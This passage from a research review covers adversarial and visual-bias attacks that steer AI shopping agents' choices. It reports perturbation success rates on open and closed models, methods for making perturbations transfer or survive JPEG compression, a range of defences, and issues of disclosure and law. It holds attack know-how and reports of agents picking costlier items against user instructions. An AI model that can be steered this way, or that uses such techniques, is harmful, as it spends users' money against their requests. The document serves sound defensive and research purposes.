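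Jiang and colleagues also tested AgentAttack. Its success rate averaged about 15% across their eight combinations of model and task, where chance alone would give 12.5%. Both teams therefore found that it barely affects choices. A second independent retest is useful because researchers who propose a new method have little reason to get the best out of an older one.

A third method, Chameleon, shows how much the limit on pixel changes can matter. Qian and Kang cite its originally reported success rates of up to 84.5%, but it reached only 31.1% in Seip and Hein's retest. The original tests allowed pixel changes four times as large, and Seip and Hein also replaced Chameleon's simulated web pages with a simpler procedure.

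### Overriding a stated price

An agent that picks the altered product in the PRAC shop breaks no instruction, because all the products are acceptable. Qian and Kang tested a more harmful case. They showed agents 200 shop screens, each with one cheap and one expensive item, and asked for the cheapest. They perturbed the expensive item's photograph to make the model output that item's screen coordinates and to make the photograph's encoding resemble those of inexpensive goods.

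| Agent or model | Access | Unaltered | Visible deal text | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | White-box | 4% | 32% | 82% |
| AppAgent | White-box | 4% | not reported | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black-box | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Black-box | 2% | 13% | 35% |

The closed models almost never chose the expensive item on the unaltered screens. They chose it more often on the altered screens, though still less than half the time. Random noise of the same size raised Mobile-Agent-v2's rate only from 4% to 7%, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the effect.

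These results depend on knowledge that an ordinary seller may not have. To target particular coordinates, the seller needs the screenshot the agent will see, or a page layout stable enough to predict where the item will be. Qian and Kang acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than being able to upload a photograph. Seip and Hein's results suggest that the assumption matters a great deal. When they computed their answer-based comparison method for one position instead of all five, its selection rate fell by about 80%.

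The black-box test was also simpler than real shopping. The closed models received one screenshot and made one click, and they could not open a product page or correct a mistake. Using two surrogates instead of one raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 13% to 41%, which suggests that a perturbation transfers better when it exploits something the surrogates share.

The encoder may be part of what they have in common. In a preliminary check, the success rate was 82% with a CLIP encoder, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. Since many developers have moved from CLIP to SigLIP, the headline figure may be too high for newer agents.

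In another preliminary test, the perturbation worked less often when the agent could read the page's code. It succeeded 82% of the time when the agent saw only a screenshot, 52% when it also received the code, and 13% when it received only the code. A version of the attack that aimed only for the coordinates succeeded 8% of the time with the code alone. Altered pixels can't affect an agent that receives no image, so this five-point difference must have another cause and gives a rough estimate of the test's error.

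### Tests on newer closed models

The closed models in these choice experiments are either old or small. In tests on more capable closed models, the model describes an image instead of choosing one. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated images and altered the first image in each pair so that models would describe it as the second, the target. They computed the changes on five open models and counted an attack as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target images at 0.5 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1.

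In August 2026, near-invisible image changes steered the model's choice 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, an average of 66.7% across the five models. Earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat easier to mislead, at 69.6% for GPT-5.5 and 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The limit on pixel changes was 16, twice the limit for PRAC.

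Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading closed models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, using only three open CLIP encoders as surrogates. To study why this works, they gave different encoders the same 1,000 images and compared which images each represented as similar. The later layers of the CLIP encoders had much in common with those of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Closed models may represent images in a similar way, though nobody outside the companies can check this directly. If they do, a change that moves a photograph toward "elephant" in one encoder should often do so in another.

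PRAC may transfer poorly to closed models because it targets the attention patterns of particular models, and these probably vary more between models than the general way they represent images. This would also fit the better transfer in *Penny Wise*, where part of the objective was to change the photograph's encoding. This explanation is still a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the age of the models.

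Scores for the same method can also vary greatly between papers. Jia and colleagues tested an older method, AdvDiffVLM, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found an average similarity of 0.297 between the descriptions of altered and target images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports 0.043 for the same method and model. Jia and colleagues did not apply their pixel limit to AdvDiffVLM, which may explain part of the difference. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that lightweight GPT-5 models resisted altered inputs better than the older GPT-4.1 models when judging whether an image and a text matched.

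High success rates at changing a model's description of an image do not show that a seller could steer a shopping agent's choices as often. The agent must still recognize a chair in the altered photograph and also prefer it to rival products. The modest effect of images alone on GPT-4.1 suggests that this is harder. None of these studies measures whether a perturbation changes the choices of the leading closed models of late 2026.

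### Use outside experiments

None of these studies reports a seller using a near-invisible perturbation in a real shop. Seip and Hein used mock websites, Jiang and colleagues built pages from film and product datasets, and Qian and Kang worked in a closed test environment. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) comes closest to ordinary use, because the researchers gave altered images to commercial chatbots through their normal web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The effect can therefore survive in a finished product, but the researchers supplied the images themselves and no purchase was involved.

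The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because an agent that buys an ordinary product has done what the user asked, and neither the shopper nor the shop would have an obvious reason to investigate. Sellers do have practical reasons not to try it. They would have to guess which models their customers' agents use, and a shop may resize or compress a photograph before any agent sees it. Rewriting the product description is easier, and it had a much larger effect in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

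## Defences and how well they work

Most defences reduce one kind of bias and do little about the others. For example, a shop that compresses its photographs may unintentionally disrupt a near-invisible perturbation, but compression doesn't remove an appealing setting such as a sunlit living room. Some defences change the images before a model compares them, some change how the model chooses, some check for manipulation, and some make the model harder to mislead.

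### Giving competing photographs the same setting

Image normalisation means editing competing images to share the same background, light and framing before a model compares them. Cherep and colleagues tested it on pairs of original and optimised photographs. A model listed every important visual difference between the two images and wrote editing instructions to remove them one by one, without changing the product, building or person. The researchers tried both one and three passes of this process, because the optimised images had built up their edits over many rounds.

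Three passes evened out the models' choices more than one pass did, but the optimised images kept some of their advantage. Contradictory answers also became more common, probably because the photographs were harder to tell apart and position decided more of the close cases. Because the analysis counts these contradictions as a separate outcome, part of the fall in the optimised images' selection rate may come from comparisons with no stable winner rather than from wins for the originals.

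Normalisation had a similar effect on people. The table shows how often they chose the optimised image over an original.

| Task | Before normalisation | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | 83% | 58% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

The average fell from 74% to 55%, which removes about four-fifths of the gap in utility. The two columns come from different groups of participants, so differences between the groups could explain some of the change.

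The defence also altered the original photographs, which picked up some features of the optimised ones. If one hotel adds gold columns to its picture, normalisation might add a little gold to its competitor's photo of a lobby. The agent would then compare altered versions of both hotels' pictures.

A more serious weakness is that normalisation can erase information the buyer needs. For houses and hotels, the instructions list "objects" and "features" among the differences to remove, which could include a balcony. For job applicants, they list appearance, clothing and accessories, so a headscarf could count as a difference. Models also often fail to notice a missing chair leg, so an image editor used for normalisation might restore the leg while changing the background. Cherep and colleagues measured how similar the images became, but not whether defects and amenities survived.

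The number of edits grows quickly with the number of options. A page of eight products has 28 possible pairs, and three passes over both images in every pair would take 168 edits. Editing each photograph once to show the product in the same plain setting would take only eight edits and would avoid copying one seller's decor into another's picture, but the study did not test this.

### Re-encoding and regenerating images

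Re-saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail, including much of a near-invisible perturbation. Seip and Hein measured this effect on PRAC, their method of drawing a model's attention to one product photo. The table shows how often each model chose the target from five products.

| Photograph | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
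| PRAC | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| PRAC, JPEG quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| PRAC, JPEG quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| PRAC prepared for JPEG, quality 75 | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |

Even light compression removed most of the effect. In the last row, the attacker expected the compression and included it in the calculation, which raised the average from 22.6% to 41.3%. On average, this recovered less than a third of the loss, though Seip and Hein describe it as a large part.

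Seip and Hein doubt that compression is a practical defence. Their stronger concern is that it can make small text harder to read, but they did not measure how much compression would harm an agent's ordinary work. A shop could reduce this risk by compressing only the product photographs and not the page's text. Seip and Hein also object that compression changes some pixel values by about 100 levels, while the attacker's limit is 8. This objection is weak, because the limit exists to keep the attacker's changes hidden, and a defender does not need to hide its changes.

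Changing the brightness had almost no effect on PRAC. Strong blur and strong random noise brought selection close to chance. Although the noise differs each time, an attacker can prepare for it by computing a perturbation that works on average over many random changes. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a guide for developers, describes doing this by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the image during the calculation. A shop must apply any treatment to every photograph, because an agent may avoid a product if only its photo is blurred, as Qwen3-VL-8B did.

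Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. Seip and Hein note that the method has not been tested on screenshots and expect it to be too slow to run at every step an agent takes. The delay would matter less if the shop purified each photograph once, when the seller uploads it. Reconstruction could still change product details, as normalisation can.

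### Relying on product data

An agent that chooses from a structured list of prices, sizes and ratings can't respond to the lighting in a photograph or to altered pixels.

An agent that reads product data instead of pictures misses whatever only the picture shows, such as the style of a chair or the condition of a used one. It is also still biased toward certain positions in a list and toward persuasive descriptions. Product data is therefore safest for facts that bind the seller, such as the price. An agent could shortlist items by those facts and look at photographs only to check that an item fits the request.

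### Repeating the comparison in another order

Order reversal removes the effect of position but can't remove a stable preference for a background. Suppose a model compares a sunlit chair with a plain one. Let $q$ be the part of its score difference that comes from the chairs themselves, $b$ the part that comes from the background, and $\gamma$ the advantage of being shown first. The difference in favour of the sunlit chair is

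$$D_{\text{first}} = q + b + \gamma, \qquad D_{\text{second}} = q + b - \gamma$$

depending on where the sunlit chair appears. Averaging the two cancels $\gamma$ and leaves $q + b$, because the background moves with the photograph. If the plain chair is better, so that $q = -0.5$, while $b = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the differences are 0.9 and 0.3. Both are positive, so the model is more likely to choose the worse chair in either order.

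Cancelling $b$ would also require swapping the backgrounds so that each chair appears once in each setting. That would need an image editor, which would bring back the risks of normalisation.

Experiments support the calculation. When Hwang and colleagues had a judge compare images in both orders, printing the instruction on one set still changed which set won. Order reversal would also miss most PRAC images, which Seip and Hein designed to work in any position on the page.

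The method is still useful for finding choices that depend on position. When the answers conflict, the agent can abstain and ask the user, or apply a rule such as buying the cheaper item. With two identical chairs, the only drawback for the user is a second query. Seo's results suggest that consistent choices are also better ones, though the requests behind them may have been easier. Abstention becomes more frequent after normalisation, so a system that uses both needs a sensible fallback rule.

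### Corrective prompts

A developer can also tell the model to ignore irrelevant features, which takes almost no effort. Hwang and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They told it in one to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the image matches the instruction, and in the other to reason step by step before scoring. The table shows how many points each edit added to the average score on the scale from 0 to 5.

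| Edit | Standard prompt | Warning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black border | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Gamma | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Keyword printed | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Brightness | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Whole instruction printed | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| "Reference Image" printed | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Boxes around objects | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Hwang and colleagues describe the prompts as partly effective, which seems generous. They measured how much each edit raised the score as a percentage of the judge's usual score, which reasoning increased from 1.36 to 1.72. This makes the effect of a black border appear to fall from 10.4% to 7.4%, although it barely changed in points. Averaged over all seven edits, the warning made no difference to the bias, and reasoning made it slightly worse. Boxes may gain influence because they direct the model's attention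 while it reasons about each object.

Prompts also did little against perturbations. Seip and Hein first tried an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything written in an image or on a web page. It lowered PRAC's selection rates by only 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a perturbed photograph contains no instruction to rank.

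They then asked the agent to reconsider whether its choice was the best product visible. The rate fell by 26.7 percentage points for Qwen3-VL, to 66.6%, but by only 0.2 points for GLM-4.6V. Some of the improvement could come from a general readiness to switch when questioned. The researchers worded the request carefully because "Are you sure?" can suggest that the first answer was wrong, but they did not report how often models abandoned an unaltered product.

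### Comparing an image with a damaged copy

A different correction addresses models that rate the technical quality of photographs, such as sharpness and noise. These ratings depend too much on what a picture shows, so a model may favour one subject over another when people find the two pictures equally clear. *Mitigating Perception Bias* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reduce this bias without retraining the model. The AAAI conference published a later version (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

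The method makes four damaged copies of a photograph, using blur, spatter, fog and excessive colour. The model sees one copy beside the photograph, reads that the copy's quality is poor, and then judges whether the photograph is good or poor. If $p_i$ is the probability of "good" beside copy $i$, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{m_j}}$$

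where $m_i$ is the probability the model gives that the copy and the photograph show the same object. Since $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1, no copy can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

The table shows the rank correlation between human ratings and those of mPLUG-Owl3, an open model.

| Images | Ordinary prompt | With damaged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone photographs (SPAQ) | 0.767 | 0.867 |
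| Everyday photographs (KonIQ-10k) | 0.672 | 0.838 |
| Everyday photographs (LIVE Challenge) | 0.721 | 0.794 |
| AI-generated images (AGIQA-3k) | 0.596 | 0.717 |
| Artificially distorted images (KADID-10k) | 0.315 | 0.700 |
| Screen images (SIQAD) | 0.333 | 0.324 |

The gains are large for every kind of image except screen images, which are mostly what web agents see. Using only the copy damaged with spatter raised the correlation for screen images to 0.385, so the type of damage that works best seems to depend on the kind of image.

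Most of the improvement comes from giving the model something to compare the photograph with. On KonIQ-10k, showing the damaged copies and asking only for a rating of the photograph produced about four-fifths of the full gain, raising the correlation to 0.805. Telling the model that the copies were poor added the rest.

Pan and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate manipulation. The method might help with a black border, because the damaged copy would have the same border and comparing the two could cancel some of the border's effect. It needs eight queries per photograph instead of one: four for quality and four to check that the copies still show the same object. It also requires the model's probabilities for each answer, which not every commercial service provides.

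### Detecting manipulated listings

A shop could look for manipulated listings instead of correcting a choice. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a detector on pages with eight items. They told it that one item was manipulated and asked which one, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Manipulation | Correct item found |
|---|---|
| Subtle rewriting of the description | 18.5% |
| Near-invisible change to the photograph | 20% |
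| Both together | 26% |
| Praise added to the description | 98% |
| Praise added to the name | 97% |

The detector did somewhat better than chance on the subtle changes but still missed at least about three-quarters of them. On a real page, where there may be no manipulated item, it would also flag honest sellers. It was nearly perfect at finding crude praise, which is useful because such praise can steer an agent almost as well as subtler methods.

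Jiang and colleagues call the result an upper bound on detection, but that holds only for GPT-4.1 with this prompt, and other detectors might do better. Seip and Hein's compression results suggest another approach: running the choice once with the original photographs and once with compressed copies, then flagging any product that wins only with the originals. An attacker who prepares for compression would escape this check more often.

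Detecting manipulation would not solve the problem of the sunlit chair, because the photograph may be genuine and the bias lies in how the model responds to it.

### Training encoders to resist perturbations

Adversarial training tries to remove a model's sensitivity to small pixel changes. At each step, the developer computes the most harmful perturbation for the current model and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model answers correctly anyway:

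$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error on the altered image $x+\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value. The inner search adds a lot of computation to training. If it takes ten steps, each update needs roughly ten extra runs through the model.

Seip and Hein proposed adversarial training for open models but did not test it. The vision encoder is a natural place for it, because many products share encoders and a perturbation must pass through one to reach the language model. Fine-tuned models often inherit a weakness to PRAC, so they might inherit resistance too.

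The protection would cover only changes of about the size used in training, and a new background or a printed number changes pixels far more. A developer could address these larger changes by training the model on pairs of images that differ only in the irrelevant feature and rewarding it for giving the same answer to both. Training on altered images helped Qwen2.5-VL-3B count unusual objects, but such gains can be narrow.

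### Safeguards around the agent

According to Seip and Hein, current safeguards for agents rely on input and output filters and on lists of trusted websites. A perturbed product photo gets past both because it contains no suspicious text, appears on a legitimate shop's page, and leads to an ordinary purchase.

NVIDIA advises developers to plan for unexpected model outputs and to add checks in the surrounding software. In its demonstration, a small model called PaliGemma 2 was shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. One altered image made it answer "go" and another made it answer "eject". Software that accepts only "stop" and "go" would block "eject" but not "go", which is more dangerous. The same kind of check would not protect a shopping agent, because every product on the page is a valid choice.

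Checks work better when software can verify the answer to the user's request. If someone asks for the cheapest charger, a short program can compare the chosen price with the others before the agent pays. This should stop the attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, provided the program reads prices from the page's data and not from the model's description of the screenshot. Software can't check a request for "the nicest chair" this way, because the answer depends on taste.

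An agent can also ask the user to confirm a purchase. This helps most when the user sees the rejected options and the reasons for the choice. Confirmation may do little against attractive staging, since people preferred the edited photographs about as often as the models did.

### Matching defences to biases

The table combines measured results with effects that follow from how each defence works. "Untested" means that no experiment described here measured the combination.

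| Defence | Misreading an object | Preference for a setting | Preference for a position | Near-invisible perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image normalisation | Untested, could hide defects | Reduced, not removed | More contradictory choices | Untested |
| JPEG compression | Untested | No effect expected | No effect expected | Near chance, weaker if the attacker prepares |
| Order reversal | No effect expected | No effect expected | Exposes it | Little effect expected |
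| Corrective prompt | Small gain in counting | Untested for product photos | Little effect | Small to moderate reduction |
| Detector | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Slightly better than chance |
| Adversarial training | Untested | Little effect expected | No effect expected | Untested for shopping agents |

The most useful missing experiment would test normalisation, order reversal and a fallback rule together. Normalisation would reduce the effect of the setting but make more choices depend on position, which order reversal would catch. Normalisation also redraws each photograph, so it might remove near-invisible perturbations, but a seller could compute a perturbation that misleads the normalising model instead. Tests using only images made without knowledge of the defence would miss this, as the JPEG results show.

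The shopping experiments measure whether a defence makes the agent choose the favoured or altered item less often. A defence could achieve that by making the agent choose at random, and none of the experiments measures whether purchases improve. A better test would include products of known quality, some with flaws visible only in the photograph, and calculate the user's regret with and without each defence.

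## Audits, vulnerability reports and legal duties

A researcher who finds that an agent prefers chairs pictured in sunlight has to decide whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, a routine used in software security, the researcher tells the company privately, the company fixes the fault, and the researcher then publishes. This works well when a shop's website shows customers each other's orders, because everyone agrees that this is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty code, and a test can confirm the repair.

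### Why a preference is hard to report

An agent's preference for sunlit chairs does not come from a single line of faulty code, so the developer might have to retrain the model to fix it, which could change its behaviour elsewhere. If the chairs themselves are identical, the agent has not made a wrong choice. A single purchase also does not prove bias, because an unbiased agent would sometimes choose the sunlit chair too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that machine-learning models lack the clear line between "exploited" and "not exploited" that security teams rely on.

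Few company policies provide for such findings. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of these flaws.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to protected data | 9 | 0 |
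| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A near-invisible perturbation belongs to a recognised category, adversarial examples, but a model's preference for sunlit rooms has no such category. When vendors explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch it. A visual preference could be excluded on any of these grounds. However, some programmes accept bias reports, and Piao and colleagues list new rewards for them among the policy changes of 2024.

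In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*. It accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The programme covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks an agent, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. A photo of a sunlit room that exploits a model's visual preference contains no such text, but it might still qualify under a clause quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The clause allows case-by-case rewards for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is harder to meet for a preference that only retraining might remove.

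The threshold of half the time would also work poorly for preferences. With two options, random choice would already select each item half the time. On a page of eight listings, a perturbation that raises an item's selection rate from 12% to 33% nearly triples its sales but stays below the threshold. A better rule for preferences would measure the change from a baseline.

### Publishing or holding back

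Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should find agents' visual preferences early because others will find them anyway, deliberately or through ordinary competition. A seller who tests ten photographs and keeps the one that sells best will gradually adapt to the agents that visit, without knowing anything about models. If researchers publish first, developers can test for the same effects and decide where not to use such agents, and users can learn to recognise the cues.

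The case for restraint is that sellers can use a list of effective edits as a guide. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure that reveals a preference can also be used to exploit it. They say they reduced the risk by studying edits that people can see and understand, and by preserving the identity of the item. This makes deception less likely but does little to prevent copying, because edits are easier to reuse when people understand them.

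The case for publishing seems stronger for visible edits. Most of the gain came from a single request to an image editor, so keeping them secret would protect little. Publishing them would also let small sellers use what large ones can discover through their own testing.

Few sellers could write the software for near-invisible perturbations themselves. Once they have it, each image takes little computing time. Qian and Kang needed about 45 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor. Seip and Hein point out that an attacker can check that an altered photograph works before uploading it. Publishing the measurements first and the ready-to-run code later would give developers some time to respond. The delay would help less with open models, because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

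### What the researchers did

Disclosure practice is unsettled. Three of the main studies neither describe warning a developer before publication nor report a developer's reply.

Cherep and colleagues promise to release their code and data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the work, with OpenAI and Anthropic providing credits for using their models, but this doesn't show that anyone at these companies received the findings in advance.

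Seip and Hein released the code and data needed to reproduce PRAC. Their ethics statement argues that new attacks have consistently led to better defences, and that open discussion matters more here because ordinary safeguards would not flag the purchase of a normal product. This argument is reasonable, but it supports publishing the result more than releasing working code on the same day.

In a paragraph headed "Responsible Disclosure", Qian and Kang ask other researchers to use the findings constructively. In security, responsible disclosure normally means telling the affected company before publishing, but they name no company in the paragraph. They did avoid real purchases and kept the altered images off live shops.

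The researchers could have notified the developers in all three cases, since the papers name the models tested. They may have seen no point in doing so, because few programmes would accept such a report.

### Twitter's bias bounty

The closest precedent for rewarding this kind of finding is a contest Twitter held in 2021. Twitter had been cropping photographs with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. In 2020, users complained that the model treated some groups unfairly. Twitter's own tests confirmed this, and in May 2021 it began showing standard photographs uncropped on its mobile timeline.

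Twitter then held a contest inviting outsiders to find further problems. It shared the model and the cropping code and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). The contest was separate from the company's security bounty program, where Twitter would close any bias report as "Not Applicable".

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the hardest part was deciding how to score the entries. The rules had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to allow for harms that nobody had anticipated. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), harms from natural images earned more points than harms that required a doctored image. The judges also considered how likely the harm was if the image was natural, and how easily someone could cause it if the image was doctored. The same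 distinction would work for agents. A model that marks down an older applicant's ordinary photograph does harm without an attacker, but someone has to add a fake office background before it can affect the decision.

The winning entry altered faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. Other entries found that the model rarely picked out white-haired people in group pictures, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. One entry showed that adding a simple border to an image prevented cropping. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes a test for class bias, in which the model favoured expensive objects over cheap ones but cheap rooms over expensive ones.

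Twitter's contest posed the same dilemma as the research on product photographs, because the evidence of bias was also a method of exploiting it. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* explains that the winner's tool edited faces so that the model was less likely to crop them out. The tool did little damage because Twitter was already abandoning automatic cropping. A company that ran a similar contest for a widely used shopping agent would take a larger risk.

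Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their pictures, so it reduced the model's role instead of trying to perfect it. It made this decision before the contest, so the contest did not cause it.

Kucenko and colleagues collect several criticisms of the competition. The scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups. The organisers did not publish the winners' scores. Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other participants received nothing.

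Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes up to November 2024. Twitter was the only company that had run one on its own AI tool. The others included a US Department of Defense contest on a language model and a contest to classify synthetic faces. None of the contests they describe tested how an agent chooses between products or job applicants.

### A common form for reporting flaws

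If a visual preference comes from an encoder that several companies use, a report to one of them will not reach the others. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The systems' forms have between 7 and 53 fields and classify problems in incompatible ways. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports.

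FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building it. The form accepts every kind of flaw, which they define as a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition includes a visual preference if someone can say which policy it violates, which might be an implicit policy that a shopping agent should serve its user.

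The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which needs separate handling. The later questions depend on these answers. If nobody has yet lost money because of an agent's preference for sunlit rooms, the researcher would answer no to the first question. The second is less clear, because a seller who stages a photograph may not have "bad intent". That answer determines whether the form treats the preference as a vulnerability or as a hazard, meaning a condition that may lead to harm.

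The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. One optional field is for statistical evidence, which a report about a preference needs. The form produces a file that software can read and forward to developers, security agencies and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Tags for vision encoders would help with visual biases, because a company may not realise that a report about another firm's product also concerns a component of its own.

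Several organisations have agreed to connect to FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A central route for reports could also attract people who want to exploit them. The system reduces this risk by not storing reports itself.

### Duties on developers and employers

The EU AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. The high-risk list includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so Article 15 would apply to a hiring tool that a perturbed portrait could mislead. It generally would not apply to a shopping agent with the same weakness, because ordinary shopping agents are not on the list.

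The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a more specific check. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

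$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. It does not require them for age, which had the largest effect on judgments of unedited faces in StylisticBias. It also does not require tests for the effects of clothing or backgrounds, so a tool that strongly favoured business suits could have impact ratios of 1 if every group wore suits equally often. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to age, but an applicant would first have to discover the bias.

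### Duties on a seller who edits a photograph

Consumer law applies more directly to sellers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits presentation likely to deceive the average consumer and change their purchasing decision. US law similarly prohibits material claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Both tests focus on people, so the outcome depends mostly on what a person would conclude from the seller's photograph.

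| Edit | False impression for a person? | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A pool that the house doesn't have | Yes | Misleading |
| A false "best seller" badge | Yes | Misleading |
| The real chair in an attractive room | Usually not | Ordinary advertising |
| A near-invisible change that makes a model see marble | No | Unclear |

The last case is difficult because the shopper may never see the photograph, and anyone who does will see the product as it is. A regulator could argue that the seller deceived the shopper through the agent. The EU directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions may fit better than its rule on misleading presentation. A marketplace could act sooner by banning such images in its terms for sellers.

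Article 50 of the AI Act may also apply to sellers. It requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which include manipulated images of existing objects or places that would falsely appear authentic. A photograph of a real hotel lobby with AI-generated gold columns could qualify as a deepfake. A disclosure would warn human guests, but an AI agent might ignore it. This duty was also originally due to start in August 2026.

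Payments to an agent's developer raise a similar problem. Shopify offers developers a 0.3% commission when a shopper buys a promoted product, and stores can add more (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Shopify asks developers to label these products but lets them choose the wording. According to the article, US and EU disclosure rules cover paid recommendations and paid search rankings, but it is unclear whether an agent's choice of one product counts as either. The article's author, who is not a lawyer, knew of no ruling on the question.

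### What a useful report would contain

A developer needs enough detail to repeat the test and judge whether the effect matters. Yu and colleagues' experiment with restyled web pages provides most of that detail for one finding, the effect of a green background on GLM.

| Information | Green background and GLM |
|---|---|
| Model version | GLM-4.1V-9B, working from screenshots |
| Task | Choose the best item on each of five saved pages |
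| Baseline | 28% of trials on the unaltered pages |
| Effect size | 77% with the green background, a rise of 49 points |
| Order test | Missing, because the green item was always first |
| Human comparison | Missing, because no people took part |

Because the human comparison is missing, a developer can't tell whether the model's preference is unusual or a common human one it has learned. A common human preference may still need correcting, but the developer would have to decide whether users want an agent that is swayed by bright colours as they are.

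The exact model version matters because an update can reverse a preference, as happened with the row that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured. A report should therefore include the original images and prompts so that the developer can rerun the test on each new version. The developer could then publish the results in the model's system card, which describes its tests and known risks.
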